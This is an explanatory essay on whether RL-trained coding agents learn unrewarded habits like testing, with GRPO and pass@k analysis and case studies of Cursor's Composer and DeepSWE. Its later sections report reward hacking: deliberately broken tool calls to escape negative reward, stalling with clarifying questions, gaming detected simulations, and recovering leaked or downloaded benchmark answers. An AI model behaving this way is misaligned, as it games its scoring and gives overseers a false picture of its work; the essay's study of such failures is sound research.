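# Unrewarded skills in coding agents trained by reinforcement learning: emergence or training artefact?

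## How a coding agent can learn a habit that no reward names

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly calling tools and reading their output until it submits a change. Developers train many of these agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In coding, the score usually comes from tests that the agent cannot see. The reward is 1 if the finished change passes them and 0 otherwise.

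Some developers report that their agents also picked up working habits that earn no direct reward. In *Composer*, the announcement of its coding model, the code editor company Cursor lists writing and running unit tests among the things the model learned "on its own". In the simplest case, a model earns reward only when hidden tests pass, and by the end of training it runs tests itself before it submits. Whether it acquired a skill depends on what it did before training, what else in the set-up favoured testing, and whether it can now solve anything it could not solve before.

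### The loop, and the training that comes before

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an open coding agent, uses a simple version of this loop. The model receives a description of a bug and a copy of the code. At each step it writes some reasoning and calls one of four tools: a command shell, a search, a file editor, or a "finish" command that submits the work. The harness, the program around the model, runs the call and adds the output to the text the model reads next. After submission, the training program runs a selection of the project's tests with a five-minute limit and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. One complete attempt, from prompt to submitted patch, is called a rollout.

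The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a later Cursor model, puts this in symbols, which a little shorthand makes easier to read. Write $a_i$ for the model's $i$-th action, $y_i$ for the tool output that comes back, and $h_i$ for the text so far, meaning the prompt and then every earlier action with its output. The model draws each action from

$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The model wrote the $a$'s and the harness supplied the $y$'s, so training adjusts only the probabilities of the $a$'s. The prompt and the tools sit on the right of the bar, which means that the same weights can behave quite differently in another harness. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, ran one untrained-for-the-purpose model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in several harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. It solved 64.0% of the tasks in one harness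 and 57.2% in another.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after three other stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of web text, code and other data. Mid-training continues with the same objective on more selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically heavier in code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers or whole example rollouts. The starting model is the model just before reinforcement learning begins.

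Developers vary the order of SFT and reinforcement learning. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi ran reinforcement learning first, then a round of SFT. They had also included agent rollouts in mid-training, so the model had already trained on a good deal of agent work before reinforcement learning began.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the terminal sometimes stalls, and the sensible response is to wait. The team kept checkpoints from every training stage, so they could see when the agent picked up this habit. At the end of mid-training, waits made up under 5% of the commands that the agent repeated. After reinforcement learning they made up about half, although none of the training tasks came from the benchmark's harness. After supervised fine-tuning on rollouts that demonstrate waiting, they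 made up nearly all. With only the first and last of these checkpoints, the team could not have told how much of the increase came from reinforcement learning and how much from fine-tuning.

### What the update does to a habit

Many of these training runs use a group-based policy gradient. Shao and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts of the same task and scores each one. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward:

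$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

The update moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token}_{i,t} \mid \text{everything before it}),$$

where the inner sum covers every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$. A positive advantage pushes the probability of all those tokens up, and a negative one pushes it down. (GRPO as first published also divides by the group's standard deviation and by the length of the output. Those divisions have side effects, which come up below.) SFT fits the same scheme: Shao and colleagues describe it as an update with a weight of 1 on every token of somebody else's text. So SFT can install a behaviour that the model never shows, while reinforcement learning has only the model's own attempts to work with.

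The formula does not depend on what a token does, so a command that runs the test suite gets the same weight as a stray comment in the same rollout.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one bug. Four run tests before submitting, and three of those pass the hidden tests. The other four submit without testing, and one passes. Four of the eight pass, so the mean reward is 0.5, and each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each failing attempt −0.5. The advantages sum to 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = +1 for the attempts that ran tests and 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1 for those that didn't. The update therefore reinforces the habit of running tests, even though the reward depends only on the final patch.

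If two rollouts pass in each half instead, the mean is still 0.5, but both sums are zero, so this task exerts no net push on testing in either direction. If none of the eight rollouts runs tests and four pass anyway, the advantages are still nonzero, but no test command appears in the sum, so there is nothing to reinforce. The probability of testing may drift a little in no particular direction, since all tokens share the same weights.

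A little algebra covers all three cases. If $m$ of the $G$ rollouts show the habit and pass at rate $p_1$, and the rest pass at rate $p_0$, the advantages of the rollouts with the habit sum to

$$\frac{m(G-m)}{G}\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

The push toward a habit is zero when none of the rollouts have it or all of them do. Otherwise, it depends on the difference in pass rates between rollouts with the habit and those without it, which is only a correlation. If the rollouts that run tests also read more code first, and the reading produced the correct patches, training still reinforces running tests as well.

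Rare habits can grow this way too. A habit that shows up in 2% of rollouts will be missing from about 85% of groups of eight, but in the remaining groups a single occurrence gets 7/8 of the gap. If the model almost never samples a habit, training has almost no chance to reinforce it.

When all eight rollouts in a group pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. With one harness, Du and colleagues found that such groups made up 44.7% of the total in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last, because the model had come to solve more tasks in all eight rollouts.

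In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO, using 32 rollouts per task and only a 0-or-1 reward. They compared rollouts of the same held-out task at the same checkpoint. Those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6), far less than the 50 points in the worked example. If half the rollouts in a group of 32 check their work and about half pass, the formula gives an average push of roughly 0.34 per task, which is small compared with random variation of about 1.4. Over a hundred tasks, the pushes add up to about 34 and the random variation to only about 14, so a small but steady advantage can still shape the model. The number of distinct verification commands after the last edit did rise over training, from 2.03 to 2.53 per rollout.

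The same data give a reason for caution about this account. The number of reading and searching calls before the first edit rose much more, from 27.2 to 40.1, yet rollouts with more of these calls than the median passed only 0.7 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simple gap in pass rates therefore does not explain the increase. Perhaps exploration raised pass rates earlier in training or on other tasks, or increased alongside some other behaviour that raised them.

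Training can also make an unrewarded habit less common. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports that under plain GRPO, the mean number of test executions per rollout fell by 45%, from 2.87 to 1.58, between the first and second pass through the tasks. This result comes from one training run, and the cause is unknown. One possible explanation is that agents run tests repeatedly when they are struggling, so the rollouts with more testing in a group tend to be the ones that fail, and GRPO then discourages testing.

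### More reliable, or able to do more

A more frequent habit is one thing and a greater ability another. To separate them, researchers let the model try each task several times. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the standard way to compute the measure, pass@k: the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. The evaluator draws $n \ge k$ attempts per task, counts the $c$ correct ones, and averages over tasks:

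$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. With eight attempts and four successes, 6 of the 28 possible pairs are both failures, so pass@2 is about 0.79. The shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which Chen and colleagues showed is biased, gives 0.75. The attempts also have to be independent draws. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses this condition because people have applied the formula to the test cases of a single submission, which are not independent draws.

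Suppose a model solved a task in two of eight attempts before reinforcement learning and in six of eight afterwards. Its pass@1 rose from 25% to 75% while its pass@8 stayed at 100%, so it became more reliable at something it could already do. If it had instead gone from zero of eight to three of eight, both measures would have risen, which would be better evidence of a new ability. But eight attempts are too few to show that the model couldn't solve the task before, since a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt fails all eight 85% of the time.

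The two measures can differ widely. Together AI's final agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified at pass@1 and 71.0% at pass@16, so on a large share of the tasks it could write a correct patch but usually didn't.

The update rule raises the probability of successes that the model has already sampled, so training would be expected to make the model more reliable at tasks it can already solve. But a habit learned on tasks the model sometimes solves can also carry over to tasks it has never solved. This can produce a first success on a few of them, which then provide a training signal too. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

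### What else could produce the habit

An agent can run tests more often after training for several reasons other than having learned from the outcome reward that testing helps.

The model may already have run tests before reinforcement learning. To find out, one can give the starting model the same tasks, with the same harness, prompt and sampling settings, and count how often it runs tests. In one of Du and colleagues' training runs, agents reread a file after changing it in 73.6% of rollouts at the beginning and 98.1% at the end, so training made a behaviour the model already had nearly universal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the corresponding check for mathematics in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave the starting model 500 problems and found that it already questioned its own reasoning, a behaviour others had admired as something that began during reinforcement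 learning.

The habit may also come from the prompt. In *Lean4Agent* (2026), a system prompt for repairing software bugs tells the agent to write and run a script that reproduces the problem. *R2E-Gym* (2025), the environment in which Together AI trained its agent, comes with a coding agent whose instructions include writing reproduction scripts and testing the fix. An agent that tests under such instructions may only have become better at following them. Researchers can check this by deleting the instruction and measuring how often the starting model and the trained model still test. If only the trained model does, it learned the habit in training and no longer needs the instruction.

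Auxiliary rewards are harder to see from outside. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes rewards for coding style and communication, penalties for poor tool calls such as leaving to-do items unfinished, and a length penalty that includes the number of tool calls. Any of these could affect testing without mentioning tests. A style reward might favour careful rollouts, in which tests are common, while a length penalty lowers the reward for each additional test run. Checking for such effects requires the full list of reward terms, and preferably a second run from the same starting model with the outcome reward alone. In a comparison of this kind in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the measure of testing after an edit was 0.311 with an added reward for good working behaviour and 0.301 with the verifier's reward alone, so the extra reward accounts for very little of the testing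 in that case.

The optimiser can change an agent's behaviour by itself. Liu and colleagues traced one such effect to GRPO's division by length. If two rollouts fail, one of 10,000 tokens and one of 40,000, each token in the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty. Failures therefore tend to grow longer, and a longer rollout has more room for test runs, useful or not. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight rollouts in a group pass but one loses 0.01 to a style penalty, this division gives that rollout an advantage of about −2.65, the same as if it had failed with a reward of 0. The Cursor researchers dropped this division because it magnifies small differences in behaviour when every rollout is equally correct. One test for such effects keeps the reward and changes the optimiser. Another keeps the optimiser and replaces the reward with random numbers, so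 any habit that still grows can't be growing because it is useful.

Finally, an apparent change in testing may come from how it is counted. An agent that used to run one test command six times and now runs three different commands once each has halved its test executions and tripled its distinct checks. Ye and colleagues found a rise in distinct commands, while *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* reported a fall in executions, so the two results may not conflict. The K2 Team measured the share of turns that the agent spends on checks, which dropped from 17.4% at the end of mid-training to 11.7% in the released model, while the pass rate rose from 37.8% to 70.2%. Someone who took more testing as a sign of skill would have concluded that the model was getting worse. Hand-picked transcripts are even weaker evidence, because an example of careful checking can turn up at any stage of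 training. A sound count uses a definition fixed in advance and covers every rollout, including failed ones, on the same tasks at early and late checkpoints, ideally in more than one training run.

Pass rates need the same suspicion, since an agent can pass without doing the work. When the K2 Team had another model read the 500 passing attempts of their released agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, it flagged 24 of them. In one, the agent had lost the data it was supposed to recover, so it downloaded the solution from the benchmark's public repository. Counting the flagged attempts as failures lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. Reading transcripts catches answers that an agent looks up during the task, but it will often miss answers that the model memorised in pretraining. Checking for those requires tasks written after the training data ended.

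## Cursor's Composer: tests, linter errors and searches "on its own"

Cursor released its first agent model, Composer, on 29 October 2025. One sentence of Cursor's announcement makes the claim about unrewarded skills. During reinforcement learning, the company wrote, the model picks up useful behaviours without help, "like performing complex searches, fixing linter errors, and writing and executing unit tests". (A linter is a program that checks code for likely mistakes and style violations without running it.)

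The announcement offers no evidence for that sentence. Cursor reported no figures for how often the model did any of these things at the start or end of training, no comparison with the starting model, and no second run with part of the reward removed. The sentence would be true if the model had never run a test before training, and arguably also if it ran tests in 60% of rollouts at the start and 80% at the end.

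Just before it, Cursor says it deliberately trained for efficient tool use, with parallel calls where possible, and for fewer unnecessary replies and fewer claims made without evidence. If the reward penalised claims made without evidence, it would have indirectly favoured testing, since running a test is the obvious way to get evidence that a fix works. Cursor did not explain how it scored such claims, so this is only a possibility.

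Lee Robinson, an engineer at Cursor, gave more detail in a conference talk the following month, which AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer* reproduces. He said that early in training the model made too many edits, some of them unnecessary, and that with more training it searched and read more files, and so found the right place before changing anything. He gave no counts, and he did not describe a similar change in testing or in fixing linter errors.

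Robinson's account is believable, partly because a better-measured run by Ye and colleagues shows the same trend. In that run, reading and searching before the first edit rose by almost half when the reward depended only on the final result. Robinson also showed a slide of two attempts at one task, where the attempt that reads and edits gets a cross and the one that also searches gets a tick. The slide illustrates how the update could reinforce searching, but it is not a measurement.

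### The tools and the unnamed starting model

Robinson said the agent had about ten tools, including tools for reading files, editing files, searching the codebase, inspecting linter errors and running terminal commands. So Cursor had supplied a tool for each of the three habits in its announcement. A model has to be told what its tools are, and the description of a tool that lists linter errors is already a hint to look at them. Training may still have taught the model when to call the tool and what to do with the output, but the model had less to learn than "on its own" suggests.

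Of the three behaviours, searching has the best quantitative evidence. Cursor built a semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning instead of exact wording, and compared agents with and without it on questions about codebases. Composer's score was 23.5% higher, in relative terms, with the tool. Nearly every model benefited, but Composer benefited particularly strongly, which Robinson attributed to its training with the same tool. That explanation is reasonable, but it relies on a comparison between different models. Testing Composer before and after reinforcement learning would give stronger evidence that the training produced the skill.

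It is harder to establish what the model did before reinforcement learning, because Cursor did not name the starting model. Within a day of the release, a Hacker News commenter complained that Cursor had not even said whether it pretrained its own model or fine-tuned an existing one. Robinson later said in his AI Engineer talk that performance began at about the level of the best open model and rose to near the frontier. Cursor's examples of the best open models at the time were Qwen Coder and GLM 4.6, both of which could already work as coding agents. If the starting model was at that level in Cursor's harness, it would be surprising if it never ran a test.

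In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that work on Composer 1 had focused only on reinforcement learning, while Composer 2 added continued pretraining. He described the company's strategy as top-down, which meant training on top of an open model to get a useful one to users quickly, and leaving pretraining for later. The first Composer therefore probably began as another developer's open-weight model. If so, its early testing habits came from that developer's training, and anyone who knew which model it was could measure them.

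### What Composer 2's training contained

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* of March 2026 is far more informative, but it covers a different model trained with a different recipe, so it cannot establish what the first Composer's reward was. It does show how much shaping can accompany a behaviour that a developer never explicitly asked for.

Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. Cursor did not name the base model when it launched Composer 2 on 19 March, according to a letter to its chief executive from the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). Within hours, an outside developer found an identifier in Cursor's network traffic that pointed to Kimi, and Cursor then confirmed it.

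The letter also cites disclosures by American AI companies that Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories had extracted capabilities from American models on a large scale, including tool use and software development. It does not show that any of these capabilities went into Kimi K2.5. If some did, the model may already have learned to run tests, by imitating other companies' agents, before Cursor trained it.

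Cursor then continued pretraining on a mix of data dominated by code, in three phases. Most of the compute went to training on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the length to 256,000 tokens, and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks came last. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a version of Kimi K2.5 that had already been through all three phases. The fine-tuning matters despite being brief, because a modest number of demonstrations that end with a test run could teach the model to run tests. An article on the next version, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

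#### A reward with several parts

Composer 2's reinforcement learning rewards code that is correct, succinct and consistent with software engineering principles. Many engineers would count writing tests for a change among those principles. A grader that applied this standard would reward writing tests directly, even if no term in the reward was named for it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says elsewhere that a strong agent must write its own tests, so Cursor's researchers clearly consider testing part of the job. The succinctness term might discourage tests, because they make a change longer.

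The length penalty, which puts a price on each test run, has the form

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $k$ and $q$ set the curvature and $x$ is a weighted sum of the tokens the model writes, the tokens its tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. A test run adds to nearly all of these, and test logs can be long. Differentiating gives the cost of one more unit of effort:

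$$C'(x) = (1+kx)^{-q}.$$

With $k=1$ and $q=\tfrac12$ (values chosen only to illustrate), one more unit adds 0.5 to the penalty when $x=3$ and 0.1 when $x=99$. The same test run is therefore penalised five times as heavily in a short attempt as in a long one. Cursor wanted this effect so that the model would answer easy requests quickly and work longer on hard ones.

With the penalty, a higher pass rate reinforces an unrewarded habit such as testing only if the gain exceeds the penalty for the extra calls. If a correct answer is worth 1, the 4.2-point advantage that Ye and colleagues found for self-checking would no longer reinforce it once that penalty exceeded 0.042. If a model tests more by the end of such training, tests may have been very useful, or another part of the reward may have offset the penalty. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the weight on each term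 of the reward, which Cursor keeps private. Cassano would not discuss the reward signal when Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked about it.

#### Removing the habits that nobody wants

Cursor's researchers also watched for emergent behaviours during training and occasionally added a reward term in response. For example, the model started to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

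Both of these are unrewarded habits in the same sense as running tests, but Cursor disliked them and trained against them. A list of habits learned "on its own" is therefore selective, because it leaves out the unwelcome habits that training penalized. The remaining habits are still real, but given this selection, a finished model with sensible habits is weak evidence that outcome rewards alone lead to sensible habits.

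Cassano said he thought Composer would know what to do even without a prompt, because the training was "intrinsically pushing the model to the right direction". If he is right, Composer's habits are learned and no longer depend on an instruction, but the developer could still have guided the model towards them during training.

### Where the gains came from

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares the Composer models with Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench, CursorBench and SWE-bench Multilingual. CursorBench is Cursor's own benchmark, with tasks from its engineers' real coding sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of public bug reports in several programming languages. Scores are percentages, and all except those in the second row come from Cursor's harness.

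| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, as its developer reported | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 scores 25.3 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scores 8.6 points higher in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Kimi's developer reported. The researchers describe the two models as similar on this benchmark.

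Kimi scored 7.9 points lower with Cursor's tools and prompt than in its developer's own evaluation. GLM-5, another open model, scored 6.4 points lower, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 2.0. These gaps suggest that much of Composer 2's gain on these tasks came from adapting to Cursor's tools, though the evaluations may differ in more than the harness. After training, it could do in Cursor's harness roughly what Kimi could already do elsewhere. On this reading, training made the model more useful to people who use Cursor but did not make it much better at fixing bugs.

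The same explanation accounts for less of the gap on Terminal-Bench, where Composer 2 still leads by 10.9 points if we use the score Kimi's developer reported. CursorBench has no outside figure. If the unfamiliar harness lowered Kimi's score by eight points there too, about 17 points of Composer 2's 25-point lead would remain.

CursorBench tasks also have shorter descriptions (a median of 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks) and larger solutions (a median of 181 changed lines, against 7 to 10). An agent has to work out what the user wants and where the problem lies, so careful searching should help more. Because the tasks come from private sessions, the model is much less likely to have seen the answers, which is a serious concern with public benchmarks. But Cursor designed its training tasks to resemble its users' requests, so the benchmark favours a model trained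 by Cursor, and some of the gain may not carry over to programming in general.

#### Pretraining or reinforcement learning?

None of these comparisons separates the effect of continued pretraining from that of reinforcement learning, because the table has no score for the model after continued pretraining but before reinforcement learning.

According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company started from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 and scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold, until post-training used more computing than pretraining had. Scores rose by 6.2 points on CursorBench, 9.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.9 on Terminal-Bench. Better pretraining can't explain these gains, but the amount of reinforcement learning wasn't the only change. Composer 1.5 also generates thinking tokens before it acts, which Cursor considers critical to the model's intelligence, and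 it learned to summarise its own work when it runs out of context. We can therefore attribute the gains only to post-training as a whole, and the scores don't show whether the model tested or searched more than before.

For Composer 2, the researchers ran a smaller experiment on how the two stages interact. They continued pretraining a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with a small, medium or large amount of computing. Each version then went through the same brief fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions with a lower loss just before reinforcement learning, meaning they were better at predicting the next token in code, earned a higher reward after a fixed number of steps.

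Because the reinforcement learning was identical, the difference must come from the earlier stage. A model's progress during reinforcement learning therefore partly reflects what it learned before, and the rise in reward over such a run is a poor measure of what the model learned from the reward. However, the experiment has only three data points, and because each run stops at a fixed step, it can't distinguish whether more pretraining raised the level the model eventually reaches or only helped it get there faster. The experiment also measured only reward, and a version that knew more about a project's libraries could earn more reward without testing its work more often.

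Cursor's choice of base model reflects a similar division of labour. The team compared Kimi K2.5 with DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 on coding knowledge, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting the company's private code. Kimi came first only on knowledge, with 83.2%, but the team also liked how efficiently it ran on their systems. They left out benchmarks of agent work because they had found that agent abilities can change drastically during reinforcement learning. This opinion, from people who have watched several such runs, supports the idea that reinforcement learning shapes working habits, but they published no before-and-after measurements of those habits.

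#### Better attempts, or new ones?

Cursor does report one result that concerns reinforcement learning alone. During Composer 2's run, both the average score and the best-of-K score rose on held-out tasks. Best-of-K is the highest score among K attempts at the same task, which is the same idea as pass@k when each attempt either passes or fails. In its summary of the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor interprets this result as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths and not just concentrating on ones it already knew.

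The result counts against a pattern other researchers have described, in which the average improves while best-of-K stays flat. Because it comes from tracking a single model through reinforcement learning, continued pretraining can't directly explain the rise.

But best-of-K can rise substantially without any new solutions. If training raises a model's success rate on a task from 2% to 20%, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 15% to 83%, even though it could already solve the task. New solution paths are the more likely explanation only if K is large enough that the starting model would also have found its rare successes. And if the score includes style or succinctness, the best attempt's score can rise even on a task the model already solved every time.

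Cassano spoke more modestly in the Sequoia Capital interview, saying that continued pretraining creates a wide distribution of code, which reinforcement learning can then "sharpen". He also suggested that reinforcement learning has two phases, though he said he had no evidence for this. In the first, the model improves very quickly because it learns to write like the experts in its training data instead of the students. In the second, improvement takes far more computing, and patterns of reasoning appear. Under this theory, the model could have learned a habit such as running tests in either phase, from experts in its training data or slowly from its own attempts.

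#### A prompt that doesn't mention tests

On SWE-bench, Cursor put only the words "please solve this github issue" before each bug report. It gave no instruction to write or run tests, so if Composer 2 ran them, the user's request doesn't explain why.

The system message in Cursor's harness might include an instruction to run tests, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't reproduce its text. The report also gives no count of how often the model ran tests. The researchers could probably get one quite easily. They had to run both Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual in the same harness to fill in the table above, so if they kept the transcripts, they could count both models' test runs without further training. Kimi K2.5 isn't quite the model that began reinforcement learning, but a high count for it would show that much of the habit came from the base model, while a low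 count would make Cursor's claim much stronger.

### The same mechanism with unwelcome results

Cursor has been much more specific about habits that it had to remove. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle of about five hours in which Cursor serves a version of the model to users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version on its benchmarks and releases it. In a comparison on live users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

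It also produced two habits that nobody had asked for. The first arose because Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer began to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the update rule is enough to produce them. Treat an attempt as a choice between two options, a broken call with probability $p$ and an honest try with probability $1-p$. Let $A$ be the average advantage of an honest try at this kind of task. A discarded attempt contributes zero, so the expected push toward the broken call is

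$$p(1-p)(0-A).$$

This is the GRPO expression above, averaged over single attempts. On tasks the model usually fails, $A$ is negative and the push is positive. Each failed honest attempt lowers the probability of trying honestly, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, the broken call becomes more likely without ever earning a reward. The broken call fades on tasks the model usually solves, because $A$ is positive there. The habit therefore appears on tasks the model is likely to fail, which can make it look like cunning. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

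The second habit Composer learned was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose reward on that part if it made none. Cursor wanted some questions, since a good engineer asks when a request is ambiguous. But the reward gave the model no reason to stop, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

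In Robinson's account, the first Composer also became more cautious about editing. It edited too much at first, then learned to look around before making changes. Robinson presents this as better judgement, and he may well be right, since the model apparently went on to make better edits. In live training, by contrast, the caution was a way to avoid being scored. Counting only edits, or only clarifying questions, would not have distinguished the two cases.

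The same problem affects testing. An agent may run more tests because it uses the results to correct its work, or because it has learned that graders give higher scores when it runs tests. Distinguishing the two would require looking at what the agent does after a test fails.

The model's habits may also differ between training and use. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and that it then tries tricks that raise its reward there. If so, the number of test runs in training rollouts might not reflect how the model behaves for a user.

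### Composer 2.5 and what followed

Composer 2.5 uses the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two training changes that make it harder to call a habit unrewarded.

The first corrects a single turn in a long rollout. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. So Cursor inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a reminder of which tools are available, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trains the model to produce those improved probabilities without the hint. Cursor applied this method to behaviours ranging from coding style to communication.

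With this method, a developer can teach almost any habit that the model would show if reminded. A hint to run the tests before finishing would teach the model to test even if the reward didn't depend on testing. Cursor doesn't say that it used such a hint. But showing that a habit in Composer 2.5 emerged without being deliberately taught would now require the list of hints as well as the list of reward terms.

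Cursor also selected and created harder tasks during the run, because Composer had begun to solve most of its training problems. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it. The project's tests for that feature provide the reward.

Composer 2.5 could find leaked answers in these tasks. In one case it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out the file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it found compiled Java code and decompiled it to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Both are complex searches, the first item on Cursor's 2025 list of useful behaviours, but here they helped the model recover part of an answer it was supposed to work out itself. Cursor caught these cases with agentic monitoring tools, but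 it doesn't say how often they occurred or how much reward they earned.

Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench 3.1, in a table that Cursor published in 2026. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on an older version of the benchmark, so the 1.9-point difference doesn't measure the improvement. The table lists an average of 37 steps per task for Composer 2.5 but doesn't break them down into searches, edits and tests.

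Cursor's newer models have appeared under another name. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Grok 4.6 was released that week, and Cursor (2026) presented it as an early look at what the two companies can build together. Composer 2.5 was still in service that autumn, and outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a disruption to it on 5 November.

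## DeepSWE-Preview and a build-repair agent: two documented runs from Qwen3-32B

Cursor's claim is hard to check because the company kept the first Composer's starting model and reward private. A similar claim about DeepSWE-Preview is easier to check because the Berkeley research team Agentica and Together AI released the agent's weights, training code, tasks and logs with it on 2 July 2025. They reported that the agent had learned to consider edge cases and look for existing tests, although its reward depended only on whether the final patch passed.

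Three months later, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025) described an agent, also trained from Qwen3-32B, that repairs failed software builds at LinkedIn. The researchers counted how often the agent used each tool before and after training, which the DeepSWE team had not done.

### From 23% to 42%

Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model that Alibaba post-trained to reason at length before it acts. The DeepSWE team wrote that it trained the agent "from scratch", meaning only that it did no supervised fine-tuning of its own on top of Alibaba's post-training.

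The 4,500 tasks came from R2E-Gym, a collection of bugs from the history of open-source Python projects. At each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, with the four tools and the 0-or-1 reward described earlier. Over 200 steps, it made about 100,000 attempts, going through the full set of tasks nearly three times. The run took six days on 64 H100 processors, and the agent's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

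The starting figure looks sound. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists the untrained Qwen3-32B at 23.2% in another harness, OpenHands, so R2E-Gym's harness doesn't seem to have held the model back the way Cursor's apparently did with Kimi K2.5. The starting model was already a working agent that could find the fault and write a correct patch on nearly a quarter of the tasks.

The final figure has two small caveats. The training script in rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* uses SWE-bench Verified as the validation set, the tasks developers use to track progress during training. If the team chose its final checkpoint by that score, 42% is slightly inflated, though this could hardly account for the 19-point rise. The validation curve also counts an attempt only if the agent submits its work, so part of the rise may come from learning to finish in time.

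Leaked answers are less likely to explain the gain here than in many other runs, because the team removed every training task drawn from a project that also appears in SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B may have memorised some solutions in pretraining, but it had already done so when it scored 23%, so they explain the gain only if reinforcement learning made the model better at recalling them.

It is harder to tell whether the agent can now solve tasks that were out of reach before, because the team reported pass@16 for the trained agent but not for Qwen3-32B. The nearest substitute is *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on R2E-Gym with the same kind of reward in a different harness. That model's pass@1 rose from 26.0% to 34.6% and its pass@8 from 50.6% to 56.8%. It could already solve far more tasks in eight attempts before training than it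 could in one attempt afterwards, so most of the gain at pass@1 could be greater reliability. The rise at pass@8 may still include some tasks it could not solve before.

### Edge cases, existing tests and thinking time

In the announcement's main example, the agent confirms that its own reproduction test passes, then reviews the fix, thinks of unusual inputs and writes a script to try them. It then finds the project's existing tests and runs those. The announcement also reports that the agent often uses about 2,000 thinking tokens on a step when working out where a bug is and how to fix it, but only 100 to 200 on a search or a scroll through a file.

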